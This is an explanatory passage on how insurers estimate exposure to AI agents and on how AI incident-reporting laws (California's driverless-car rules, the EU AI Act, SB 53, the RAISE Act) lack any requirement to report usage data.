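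For AI, the group average is the hardest part to estimate. Trout and colleagues say that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from policies that neither mention nor exclude AI, so insurers often don't know how much of this risk they cover. Old claims also go out of date quickly as agents improve. Three companies supply the models behind over 80% of deployments, so one defect could produce claims from many clients at once, but the simple formula treats these claims as independent. The paper therefore suggests that insurers supplement claims with technical test results and work with model providers to track how much their clients use AI.

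### Which rules require usage figures

California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report both their mileage and their collisions. According to Abraham and colleagues, no other part of the AI incident record has both kinds of data. Federal crash reports do not include mileage, so Mengesha and colleagues had to use company and industry figures to estimate the total distance driverless cars covered.

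Newer AI laws focus on individual incidents. The EU AI Act gives companies 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if someone has died, and 2 for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, uses the same definition of an incident. Neither Sidhu and colleagues nor Mengesha and colleagues mention any duty under these three laws to report how much people used the system.

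The EU Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data after release, which could include usage data, but Mengesha and colleagues note that the Act specifies no method of analysis. The Act also doesn't require authorities to combine or publish the incident reports, and the two state laws don't require publication either. Outsiders may therefore still have to count incidents from the news and guess the exposure.
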